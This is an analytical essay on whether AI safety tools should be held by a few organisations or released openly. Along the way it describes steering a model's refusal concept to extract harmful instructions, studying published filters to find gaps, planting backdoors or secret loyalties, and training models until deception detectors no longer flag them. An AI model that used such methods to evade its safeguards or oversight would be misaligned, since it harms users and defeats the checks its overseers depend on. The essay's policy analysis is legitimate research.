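# Who should hold powerful AI safety tools: the risk of corruption under concentrated control and the risk of misuse under open release

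## What the dilemma is and which tools it concerns

AI safety tools are the software and methods people use to inspect, test, steer or restrict AI models, for example by reading the numbers inside a model as it works or blocking part of its output. The organisation or person that holds a tool controls it and decides who may use it. This gives the holder power over the model and some power over everyone who relies on its answers. Researchers have long disagreed about who should hold these tools. The choice involves two risks, and reducing one tends to increase the other. If a few organisations keep the tools, they might use them for hidden ends, their own or someone else's, which is corruption. If they publish the tools, outsiders with bad intentions can get them too, which creates a risk of misuse.

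A method published in *Science* in February 2026 illustrates the dilemma. Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin found a way to locate a concept inside a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and to strengthen or weaken it. Such a model converts text into lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce the next word. In an example from MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers took 100 prompts about conspiracies and 100 about other things, and trained a separate algorithm to recognise the numerical pattern that set the first group apart. That pattern is the model's internal representation of "conspiracy theorist".

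In simplified form, let *h* be the model's internal numbers at some layer and *v* the pattern for a concept, a list of the same length. Monitoring the concept means measuring how strongly *h* points in the direction of *v*. Steering the model means replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where a positive *α* strengthens the concept in the answer and a negative *α* weakens it. Monitoring and steering use the same *v*. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding *v* takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor, with fewer than 500 training examples. The team looked for 512 concepts, from the fear of buttons to a liking for Boston.

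A safety tester would mostly want to read a model's internal patterns. According to the 2025 preprint *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, detectors that use these patterns catch false statements and toxic content more accurately than AI models that judge the finished text. A tester could look for deception in the same way, but with some caution. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues warn that such detectors pick up correlations, so the pattern they find may not cause the behaviour.

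The researchers used the method to strengthen political bias and a conspiratorial outlook, and got one model to claim that the COVID vaccine was poisonous. A company could use the method much more weakly to make every answer its model gives favour a product or a politician, and users would see only the finished text.

An attacker wants fewer refusals. The team weakened the concept of refusal in a model and got it to explain how to use cocaine and to produce Social Security numbers, which may have been invented. They also got instructions for robbing a bank by strengthening "anti-refusal". None of this is very dangerous in itself, but the method did overcome refusals, and the team has put its code online for anyone to use.

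### Five kinds of tool

Steering is one of several kinds of safety tool, which differ mainly in whether they require the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers produced by training. Someone with the weights has white-box access and can watch or change the model's internal activity. Black-box access means only being able to send questions and read answers.

Inspection tools come mostly from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and they need white-box access. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches, which are to take a network apart and work out what each part does, or to start from a concept and search for the part that corresponds to it. Outsiders can do this work when the weights are public. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) audits two open-weight models with "persona vectors", which are patterns like *v* for character traits.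 For 16 of 17 traits relevant to a clinician, the models' natural tendencies matched what experts thought desirable. Where the standard procedure failed to extract a trait, the auditors could recover it by using the vector from a related version of the model. This finding is a useful warning for developers, but it is equally useful to someone trying to bring out a trait the developer had suppressed.

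Steering also needs the weights, or at least control of the machine running the model, but it leaves the weights unchanged. *VSPO* (2026), a paper on behavioural control, presents it as the lighter alternative to fine-tuning, since the change lasts only while someone applies it. Companies have considered steering for commercial products. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, listed steering vectors among the methods for safeguards in Claude Fable 5 that users would not see, in text that Simon Willison quoted on his blog. *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* (Dent, 2026) reported that the company reversed this policy.

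Alignment training changes the model's weights, so the new behaviour stays. Anthropic published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, for Claude Fable 5 and the related model Claude Mythos 5. It describes extensive further training meant to bring the model's behaviour into line with a written "constitution". Paid workers contribute by choosing between answers. This training requires data and computing power as well as the weights.

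Automated auditing uses software, often another AI model, to put a model through many test situations and grade the results. Much of it requires only black-box access, but the developer still has an advantage because it can test versions that outside evaluators get only if the developer provides them. For example, Anthropic ran part of its weapons-related testing on a copy of Mythos 5 from which it had removed the harmlessness safeguards.

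Deployed safeguards run alongside the model while people use it. Those in Fable 5 are classifiers, programs that detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through its answers, and the building of rival frontier models. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request goes to an older model, and the user receives a notice. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. A classifier that reads only text can work without the weights of the model it guards, but it needs an operator who controls the service, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave the classifier out.

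Each kind gives different openings to a dishonest holder and to a malicious outsider.

| Kind of tool | Access it needs | What a dishonest holder could do | What a malicious outsider could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Weights | Find a fault and keep quiet about it | Find where a model's refusals come from |
| Steering | Weights, while the model runs | Tilt answers on chosen subjects without telling users | Weaken refusals or strengthen a political slant |
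| Alignment training | Weights, data and computing power | Train in a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition to advance one actor's interests | Retrain a downloaded model to drop its limits |
| Automated auditing | Mostly questions and answers | Publish only the flattering results, or train the model to pass the test | Search in bulk for prompts that get past the safeguards |
| Deployed safeguards | Control of the service | Block rivals or critics in the name of safety | Study a published filter to learn what it misses |

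### Code, weights and degrees of release

An outsider can inspect, steer or retrain a model only if they have its weights. Publishing a tool's code is therefore very different from publishing a model's weights, though people call both openness. Strictly, open source means code that anyone may use, change and pass on. Open weights means a model that anyone can download, with or without the code and data used to make it.

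In the *Science* paper, the researchers tested their method on models anyone can download, such as Llama and DeepSeek. They released their code but, as UC San Diego notes, could not test the method on closed commercial models such as Claude. Only the company that has a closed model's weights can use a white-box tool on it, even when the tool is open. The release therefore gave Anthropic another way to examine Claude but gave Claude's users none. For Llama, it made the tool available to testers and attackers alike.

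In the reverse case, the weights are public and the tool is secret. The tool's holder then has an advantage over everyone else who uses the model, as long as no one else works out the method. This technique takes so little computing power that the expense would not hold anyone back.

Closed weights are also not fully secure. Anthropic judged that a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. An attacker who stole the weights could run every published white-box tool on them.

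A developer has many options between secrecy and full release. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) arranges them by how much skill someone else would need to reproduce the result. They range from a vague description of what the system achieved, through pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-plain language) and source code, to a trained model with tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power others need to copy the work, which slows both criminals and honest researchers. A developer can also delay publication, as computer security researchers do when they give a company time to repair a flaw before describing it in public.

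Other arrangements let people use a tool without possessing a copy. The holder can run the tool on its own machines and let customers reach it over the internet. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) calls this structured access and recommends adding identity checks on customers. The holder can also use vetted access, which restricts use to approved parties on conditions that it can enforce or withdraw. Anthropic plans a version of this for biologists who want Mythos 5. Under both arrangements the holder can change or end access later, whereas nobody can recall the copies once code or weights are public.

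### How a holder goes wrong

The power to withdraw access is reassuring only if the holder is honest, and a holder can become dishonest in more than one way. In the simplest case, an employee or executive uses the tool for private ends. For example, an engineer with access to a steering system could bias a popular model's answers about a company they own shares in. Security rules and activity logs are the obvious defence, but they help little when the abuser is responsible for the logs.

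Institutional drift can happen without anyone intending harm. An organisation builds a tool for safety, then finds that the tool also protects revenue or reputation, and its purpose shifts a little with each decision. Sharkey and colleagues see the conditions for this in interpretability, where company teams have great influence. They write that companies publish more selectively than universities and often have financial conflicts of interest, and that an organisation that chooses what to reveal can use transparency to mislead. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues similarly warned developers against using concern about misuse as an excuse for more secrecy than the danger requires, for instance when the real motive is competition. A developer can both fear misuse and want to compete, and may not know which motive led to the decision.

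Capture occurs when an outside interest, such as a government or an industry, gains control of the holder or of the regulator meant to oversee it. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes one way this could happen to an AI company that has built the skills and systems to secretly alter a model's answers as it produces them. A government could pressure the company to use them for other purposes, much as governments have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech. This is a forecast, but a plausible one, because complying would take the company little extra effort once the systems exist.

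Pressure can also go through the regulator. In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem, and used this to argue against regulation. Sharkey and colleagues, many of whom work on those advances, call the claim false. The misleading submission shows an industry interest using the reputation of safety research to weaken oversight, though it falls far short of regulatory capture.

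### The dilemma since 2018

The 2018 report is an early and unusually frank statement of the whole problem. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors included Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who were then at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic. The report deals mainly with misuse, and one idea it suggests studying is central access licensing, in which people use an AI capability at a central location, such as a group of secure data centres, while the underlying code stays with the provider. The provider can limit how fast people use the service, which makes some large-scale attacks impractical, and can ban malicious use in its terms, which gives it a clear basis for legal action.

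The scheme was meant for services such as image recognition, but it carries over to safety tools with little change. A company could run a model and a steering method on its own computers and let customers choose from a list of permitted adjustments. A customer could ask for shorter answers, for example, but could not switch off refusals.

Brundage and colleagues listed several drawbacks of concentrating AI services in a few organisations. Doing so keeps the technology from well-intentioned researchers as well as from criminals, and a patient attacker may still be able to reconstruct a model by querying it many times. It may also increase the potential for malicious use at those organisations, by insiders and by people who act with the organisation's approval. Providers could, for example, plant backdoors, hidden triggers that change a system's behaviour, and users might never know. Some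 people at the workshop thought the concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless set it aside as a systemic risk outside their scope, and left a question for later research: "How can a user determine whether a service provider is malicious?"

Five years later, Hendrycks and colleagues returned to the problem, calling misuse by citizens "bottom-up" and misuse by governments and corporations "top-down". They argued that a government afraid of bottom-up misuse might try to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, and that this could easily overcorrect and end in entrenched totalitarian rule. They called for a balance in who gets access and suggested measures that might help to find it, including structured access and legal liability for developers, but they gave no rule for telling when the balance is right.

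No one has settled the dilemma since. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics. They found that safety researchers study open-weight models mainly as a source of misuse, while ethics researchers ask who is accountable for AI systems, who controls them and who can afford them. They call the question of how much centralised control is justified "the central disagreement", and technical answers to it are still missing. This comes from their closer reading of the 163 papers that seriously engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own. A language model did that reading and nobody checked its coding independently, so the exact shares deserve little weight. The quotations they reproduce still show the split. One group of researchers argues that open weights are probably essential as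 protection against a company that reverses its strategy, while another pair weighs malicious use against concentration of power and concludes that the right form of release depends on the domain. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, which may be one reason the argument has moved so little.

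## The case for keeping the tools with a few trusted holders

People who want to restrict safety tools usually start by pointing out that publication is permanent. The AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) that even if someone deleted every copy of a finding from the internet, a reader could remember the method and rebuild it. A holder that is unsure how dangerous a tool is can wait and still release it later.

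The number of people who get the tool also matters, because defenders have to stop every harmful use and an attacker needs only one to succeed. Suppose each person with access independently has a small chance *p* of using the tool to do serious harm. Among *n* people, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 0.2% for a group of 20, but serious harm is almost certain if the tool is released to 100,000 people. These figures are invented, and the formula ignores how much damage each person could do. An employee who can steer a model with millions of users could do far more damage than a typical stranger with a downloaded copy, so the small group is safer only if vetting and oversight work on its members.

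A small group can still share its findings, watch what members and customers do with them, and change the rules when it learns something new. Anthropic, for example, tightened its terms and filters to stop people from using Claude to find new ways of breaking widely used cryptography (*Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*).

Another argument applies to safety tools in particular. If researchers publish a good detector for deception, companies may train their models until the detector no longer flags them, and end up with models that deceive in ways it misses. Hobbhahn and Chan therefore wanted to keep some tests in reserve. It is still unclear how serious this problem is. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, describes using a detector of made-up statements to reward a model during training.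 The company ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, and after long training the detector still worked on the trained model. Goodfire also suggests using different techniques for training and testing, though it calls all such solutions hypothetical for now.

### The 2023 debate on interpretability research

Interpretability had developed as an open field, and in 2023 some of its supporters began to ask whether it should stay open. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, argued that it should eventually close. Soares supported the research and thought it one of the better ways to improve humanity's chances. But people who understand how a model works can also more easily build a stronger one. Soares expected that if the field progressed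 far enough to matter for safety, it would find serious improvements in AI capabilities before then, and that it would have to go private before finding them.

Soares wanted a network across several organisations whose members would share everything with each other and promise not to use it to build more powerful AI. Soares did not ask researchers to make their work private immediately, because in 2023 the field seemed far from any dangerous insight and secrecy would have held back its growth. It also seemed much more urgent to Soares to stop people publishing work aimed directly at making AI more capable. The plan is difficult because researchers would have to recognise a dangerous result before they published it. When Hobbhahn and Chan asked for an opinion, Soares described the closed community as something to create with "magic coordination powers", which suggests that it would be very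 hard to set up.

Hobbhahn and Chan proposed that researchers weigh, case by case, how easily a finding helps alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, against how much it helps capabilities. They thought a finding could help capabilities by improving models directly, giving other researchers an idea, or speeding up their experiments, for example by showing early whether a model has learned some concept. They knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had also made them more capable, and of only two papers that had taken their main idea from interpretability. They did not find this very reassuring, because they expected the tools to become more useful for both alignment and capabilities as the tools improved.

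Hobbhahn and Chan considered basic insights into how networks function the riskiest to publish, because they can change how people design and train models. Methods for detecting something inside a model carry less risk, and further evidence for a known result carries very little. They also advised authors to consider who needs to read the work. Risky work would start in a private document for a few trusted colleagues. The wider options, in order, are a specialist forum, a public preprint and a major conference, where most readers care more about capabilities than alignment. Hobbhahn and Chan added that a few findings probably account for most of the good and most of the harm, so an author can learn little from five harmless publications about whether a sixth, more important one is safe.

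One of the findings Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind came from researchers at Anthropic, who described "induction heads", parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what followed it. This basic insight helped safety researchers understand how models learn from the text in front of them, but it was just as available to anyone designing a new kind of model. By Hobbhahn and Chan's test, the researchers should have shared it with a small group first.

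Anthropic published its work on induction heads, and in December 2022 another team cited it as an inspiration for H3, a design that replaces attention, the part of a standard model that compares each word with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computing attention needs, but only a little more than doubles it for H3. Another design, Hyena, built on H3. The test is meant to catch this kind of consequence. Yet Chan, commenting on a later post, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, knew of no real advance in capabilities from such work, and especially none that had lasted as models grew. On that evidence, keeping induction heads private would have deprived safety researchers of an important result and prevented very little. Chan did not conclude that everything should be public, because so few ideas of any kind last in this field that one failure is weak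 evidence, and a single idea that did last could have a very large effect.

Hobbhahn and Chan were mainly worried about faster AI progress, which honest developers can cause by reading a paper and building a stronger model, leaving safety research further behind. Their ranking is therefore a poor guide to malicious use. They put detection methods in a lower risk group because such methods rarely lead to new kinds of model. But the steering method in *Science* uses the same internal pattern to detect a concept and to change it, so someone who can detect refusal can also weaken it. This would help an attacker much more than induction heads would, even though induction heads would rank as more dangerous under the 2023 test.

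### Rules aimed at misuse

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, has proposed restricting a small class of models because of the risk of misuse and leaving the rest open. In testimony to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee, available at openparliament.ca, he considered models that could help discover new drugs but might also help someone make an extremely powerful bioweapon. He said that releasing such models openly and forever could produce an unstable world that nobody could control. He also told the committee that "we should open source all the ones we can that don't impose those risks".

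Bourgon was talking about models, so the rule needs some adjustment for tools. Steering and inspection tools are useless without a model's weights, so developers who kept the weights of the most dangerous models closed could publish many such tools at little risk. If they released the weights, restricting the tools would matter more but be harder to justify as a complete defence, because an attacker could retrain the model instead.

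Goodfire has tried restricting the tool itself. *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, published in December 2024, covers Ember, a service that lets customers adjust a model's concept patterns, or "features". Before release, Goodfire removed features linked to dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered customers' inputs and the model's outputs. Safety researchers could email to request access to the removed features, and Goodfire said it would evaluate each request carefully. This is a sensible version of vetted access because it lets researchers with a good reason use the features while withholding them from ordinary customers. However, it only covers Goodfire's own service, and an attacker can use the published *Science* code instead.

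Goodfire's more recent contracts are much less specific. Its newer platform, Silico, lets customers bring their own models, and *Build AI models the way you write software* offers access on request. The June 2026 version of the *Silico Terms of Use* allows customers to use the platform only for internal business purposes and forbids them to break the law with it, copy it, resell it or reverse-engineer it. Goodfire can suspend a customer if their use creates a security or legal risk, or if a government authority asks it to. The *Master Services Agreement*, from May 2026, has similar limits and lets Goodfire monitor how customers use its services. Neither contract mentions removing harmful features or lists forbidden kinds of steering.

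Goodfire may well apply stricter checks when it chooses customers, or in individual order forms, which override the Silico terms where they conflict. Outsiders can't see the customer screening or the order forms. The company's public commitments on misuse are less clear now than they were in 2024. The responsible development section of its 2026 essay covers training against detectors and self-improving AI, but has almost nothing on malicious customers.

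### A secret with a known repair

The reasoning behind a recent decision to withhold cryptography research also applies to safety tools. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Before going public, they reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models.

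Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July, when it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in production. The December weaknesses are in cryptography that people already rely on, so publishing the methods could have helped criminals and spies straight away.

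Secrecy is also unusually easy to defend in the December case because defenders already know what to switch to. The US standards body NIST has issued post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. According to the two companies, these rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Let *R* be the time defenders need to finish switching, and *A* the time until attackers find the weaknesses on their own. If the companies had published everything, users would have been exposed for up to *R*. With secrecy, they are exposed for *R* − *A*, and not at all if *A* is longer than *R*.

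This works only if secrecy doesn't make *R* longer. Here secrecy probably adds little to *R*, because a bank can adopt the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But when nobody knows how to make the repair, someone has to invent it, and secrecy excludes most of the people who might. The wait then has no obvious end, and secrecy may lengthen *R* by more than its benefits justify.

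The timing was also good. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quoted, had said in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the move to post-quantum methods was already under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish switching their systems in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Many other organisations will surely take longer. The companies acknowledged that labs outside the United States are also doing this research, so *A* may be short, and nobody outside the companies can estimate it without knowing what they found.

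The secrecy caused problems even in this favourable case. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of mixed messages before the announcement. The National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up of encryption upgrades, while a separate government statement the same day denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Rumours spread that AI was close to solving a famous mathematical problem with large consequences for encryption, cryptocurrencies plunged, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the situation was. In December, outside cryptographers had no code to run, so they couldn't check for themselves. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that researchers with a full attack like the one on HAWK can send out the code and let anyone confirm that it recovers the keys.

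Safety researchers can sometimes withhold a finding until the flaw it exposes is fixed. If an interpretability team finds a way to switch off refusals in its company's closed model, it can keep the method secret while colleagues retrain the model, and publish afterwards. The company can't fix copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so in that case secrecy only delays misuse.

### What critics say about secrecy and trust

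Critics of closure say it slows down the research it is supposed to protect. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who gave Hobbhahn and Chan an opinion, wanted a large and thriving field that included academics, and thought "do no harm" was an unrealistically high standard for it. Nanda cared more about which projects people choose than about whether they publish them, because most work that would be harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. An inspection tool also gets better when thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small things, and a private circle doesn't have that many users. Newcomers lose the most because, as Hobbhahn and Chan acknowledged, the inner circle usually leaves them out.

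Soares argued for accepting these drawbacks later, once the findings become dangerous enough. That is reasonable if a network of trustworthy people exists by then, but the 2023 proposals include little about how to choose them. Hobbhahn and Chan's inner circle consists of people the author trusts to keep the work confidential, which describes friendship or reputation more than a standard for choosing members. Another contributor, identified only as Lucius, noted that organisations had hardly any infrastructure for sharing sensitive results securely, and suggested starting on vetting and non-disclosure agreements before anyone needed them. But a non-disclosure agreement only stops members from passing on a tool, so they could still abuse it themselves.

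Governments raise the same difficulty. The NSA, which cited private disclosures from AI companies in its December warning, defends American networks and also breaks other countries' codes. There is no sign that it has used the weaknesses the companies disclosed for spying, but an agency with both jobs has a reason to want some of them left unfixed for a while.

Stephen Casper, another of the researchers Hobbhahn and Chan consulted, came closest to a usable standard. Casper thought that researchers should often avoid work too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it should have no stake in the profits. Few of the current holders would meet that standard. Goodfire sells its tools, and Anthropic is one of its backers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names Goodfire as one of four outside groups that will assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside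 the company. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI has also looked into buying Goodfire. If the sale had gone through, anyone who had trusted Goodfire as an independent company would have had to reconsider that trust.

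## The case for releasing the tools openly

Supporters of open release expect doubts like those about Goodfire's independence to arise eventually with any holder. Owners sell companies, new executives change priorities, and governments apply pressure. The risk with a single holder grows over time, much as the risk of open release grows with the number of users. Suppose a holder has a 3% chance of going wrong in any year. Over *t* years, the chance that it goes wrong at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.03)ᵗ, or about 26% after ten years and 46% after twenty. The 3% is invented, and good oversight could lower the yearly risk, but the cumulative chance never falls. Publishing a tool removes this risk because no later owner can take the copies back.

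Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously but objects to letting a handful of private companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems and which research they may do. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, had already explained why such an arrangement might go bad even if the companies start out honest. Howard was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models.

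Howard starts from the premise that these models are general-purpose, like computers. Nobody can guarantee that a full model will never help with a crime, just as nobody can build a computer that is useless for blackmail. A developer that has to give such a guarantee can only keep the model and sell a narrow, filtered service. Its staff can still retrain the model, study its internal activity and change its weights, which is what inspection and steering tools are for. Howard expects this difference in access to attract the wrong people, some of whom will steal the weights or bribe someone for them. Others will work their way into senior jobs at the companies that have the models, or at the government departments that regulate them. A licensing board would be an especially tempting target, since it would decide who may build the most powerful technology in the world.

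The point about jobs matters most for safety tools, because it applies even to a holder whose current staff are all trustworthy. But it is a prediction, and Howard supports it mainly with general remarks about how companies and ambitious people behave. Howard also argues that weights are so easy to copy that restricting them is pointless, which is in some tension with the worry that a few companies would keep the power to themselves. Howard answers that the copies would go to criminals, governments and people with the right friends, while everyone who follows the rules would have only the filtered service.

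### Tools that favour defenders

In 2022, before his more cautious advice with Chan, Hobbhahn argued that many interpretability tools help people working on safety more than they help anyone else. *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* uses an analogy from biosecurity. Researchers who make a virus deadlier to study it are certain to end up with a dangerous virus but may not find a vaccine, and someone else could alter the virus to evade any vaccine they do find. A vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without requiring anyone to create a new threat. Hobbhahn thought interpretability was usually more like the broad vaccine.

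A safety team can act immediately on what an interpretability tool reveals, for instance by shutting down a dangerous model, while someone who wants a more capable model has to do further work to turn the same information into an improvement. Researchers can also use the tools on weak models, without building a stronger one first, and during training, before the public can use the model. Methods often transfer from one kind of model to another. Researchers applied the idea of circuits, groups of connected parts that together perform a step of a computation, first to image-recognition networks and then to language models. People can make a model stronger by trial and error without understanding it, but Hobbhahn doubted that they could make it safe that way.

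Hobbhahn made exceptions to the case for openness. A very good understanding of one narrow phenomenon might give defenders almost no advantage. Hobbhahn's example was Neel Nanda's analysis of "grokking", in which a network that has memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule. Someone might use that insight to make models learn faster. Nanda replied that this was the least worrying kind of interpretability work because it concerned toy models far from the leading systems, and Hobbhahn agreed that publishing it had been right on balance. Hobbhahn was more generally wary of results that show how to improve a system but not why it improved. The post suggests sharing risky findings with a select group. One commenter wanted to keep the best tools off the internet altogether, because developers train models on its contents and a deceptive model could learn what the tools look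 for.

As in the later post with Chan, the defender's rivals are people making AI more capable, usually with no bad intent. The defender's advantage is less certain against malicious users. Publishing an inspection tool doesn't create a new weapon, but attackers can use a steering method as easily as developers can. A tool that only finds faults would fit the argument better, but inspection and steering often come in one package.

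Anthropic released such a package in May 2025. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) describes code that draws an "attribution graph", a partial map of the steps a model took to reach an output. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show a feature for Dallas feeding into one for Texas, which feeds into one for Austin. Outsiders can make graphs for their own prompts, then annotate and share them on the website Neuronpedia. They can also change a feature's strength and see whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

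The code works on popular open-weight models. Anthropic's examples used Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, which are much smaller than commercial models, to study multi-step reasoning and how a model represents different languages. A student can now investigate either question without Anthropic's permission, but can't use the code on Claude, whose weights are closed. An attacker probably gains little, because models this small have few dangerous abilities to exploit. Anthropic also asked outsiders to improve the tools and to look for circuits in graphs it had not yet analysed. It later gave Petri, its automated auditing tool, to a nonprofit.

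That invitation relies on the common claim that many users find faults one organisation misses. Howard quotes researchers from Stanford and Princeton who told the US government that experts can find and fix security flaws more easily in open models. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes a similar but more careful case in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It concedes that a single company may or may not be better at spotting bugs than a large and varied group of volunteers, and adds that the people who repair software already struggle to keep up with bug reports. More users would probably find more faults in a deception detector, but someone would still have to fix them.

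### Copies that nobody can withdraw or watch

Some people can't safely trust any company, however good its record. The Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay by Alex Gladstein, begins with a dissident, perhaps in Iran or Thailand, who needs AI to help plan a protest before morning. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions. A government can ask the company for them, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal them. Closed services also generally require a credit card from a trustworthy bank, which excludes billions of people. An open-weight model running on her own laptop avoids these problems.

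Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), which trains activists to use AI. They have built apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. Gladstein admits that running models locally is still at an early stage, and that models small enough for a phone are too weak for the assistants activists need. Laptops can run increasingly capable models. An August HRF newsletter highlights Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model that runs on a high-end personal computer and would have competed with the best closed models a year earlier. Activists without such a computer can use a secure enclave, sealed hardware that processes encrypted questions so that the provider can't read them. According to HRF, these services currently work only with open models.

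HRF also warns that Qwen 3.8 27B may carry Chinese Communist Party censorship and propaganda from its development. The dissident's questions would be private, but she could not easily tell whether the model's answers were slanted. This is a strong reason to publish inspection tools as well as weights. With a published tool, someone she trusts could look for censored topics inside the model, and might use steering to weaken the censorship, without asking the Chinese developer or an American company. If a company kept the only good tool, she would have to trust that company's assessment of the model.

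Authoritarian governments can download the same models and tools. Gladstein answers that they already use AI for surveillance and censorship on a huge scale, so activists who go without it fall further behind. This is convincing for a state as capable as China, but less so for a poor dictatorship that couldn't have built a good model itself.

### Protecting the targets

If attackers will get the tools anyway, governments could put more effort into protecting what they would attack. Howard wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development, mostly by making people liable for what they do with it. Howard also wanted them to secure sensitive equipment, such as benchtop DNA printers that criminals might use to make dangerous pathogens. Securing every such printer would be a big job, but Howard thought it much smaller and less intrusive than restricting the world's computers.

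The Stimson Center applied the same idea to Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave access only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so they could repair their systems first. Stimson expects open models with similar abilities within a year, and argues that restriction can only provide a short delay. It wants governments to use that time for faster patching and stronger defences. Instead, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

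Stimson also describes how suddenly access can end. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, Amazon told White House officials about a way around the model's safeguards. The White House then imposed export controls that covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic pulled both Fable 5 and Mythos because the rule was so complicated to follow. Foreign customers lost the models even if they had done nothing wrong. A government could cut off a hosted steering or inspection tool in the same way, but not a copy on a researcher's own machine.

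Even so, Stimson accepts that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, the first model of its kind. The group that got early access used it to find and patch flaws, so restricting access can also help improve defences. Stimson doesn't show that limiting access took money away from security work, and the government could have funded both. Howard's advice not to hurry also looks weak now. It relied partly on an estimate that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at less than 1%, and Mythos appeared less than three years after Howard gave that advice.

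### The Open Weights letter

The biggest show of support for openness in 2026 came from industry. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, had 25 signatories at its launch and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft, which hosts the letter. The signatories include Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

The letter asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. It opposes "premature restrictions" on open models. It also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, and asks lawmakers to address unlawful copying with narrower rules. On safety, it argues that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.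 It acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Evaluation frameworks are the closest thing to safety tools that the letter mentions. It doesn't ask companies to publish their inspection or steering methods, and it doesn't commit signatories to releasing anything, so OpenAI and Google could sign it and still keep their best models closed.

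The timing partly explains this. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter while arguing against a possible ban on Chinese open models, and that a senior executive at Replit, another signatory, also criticised the idea. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thinks the letter was meant to prevent restrictions justified on safety grounds, and considers the worry about such restrictions reasonable after what happened to Fable 5.

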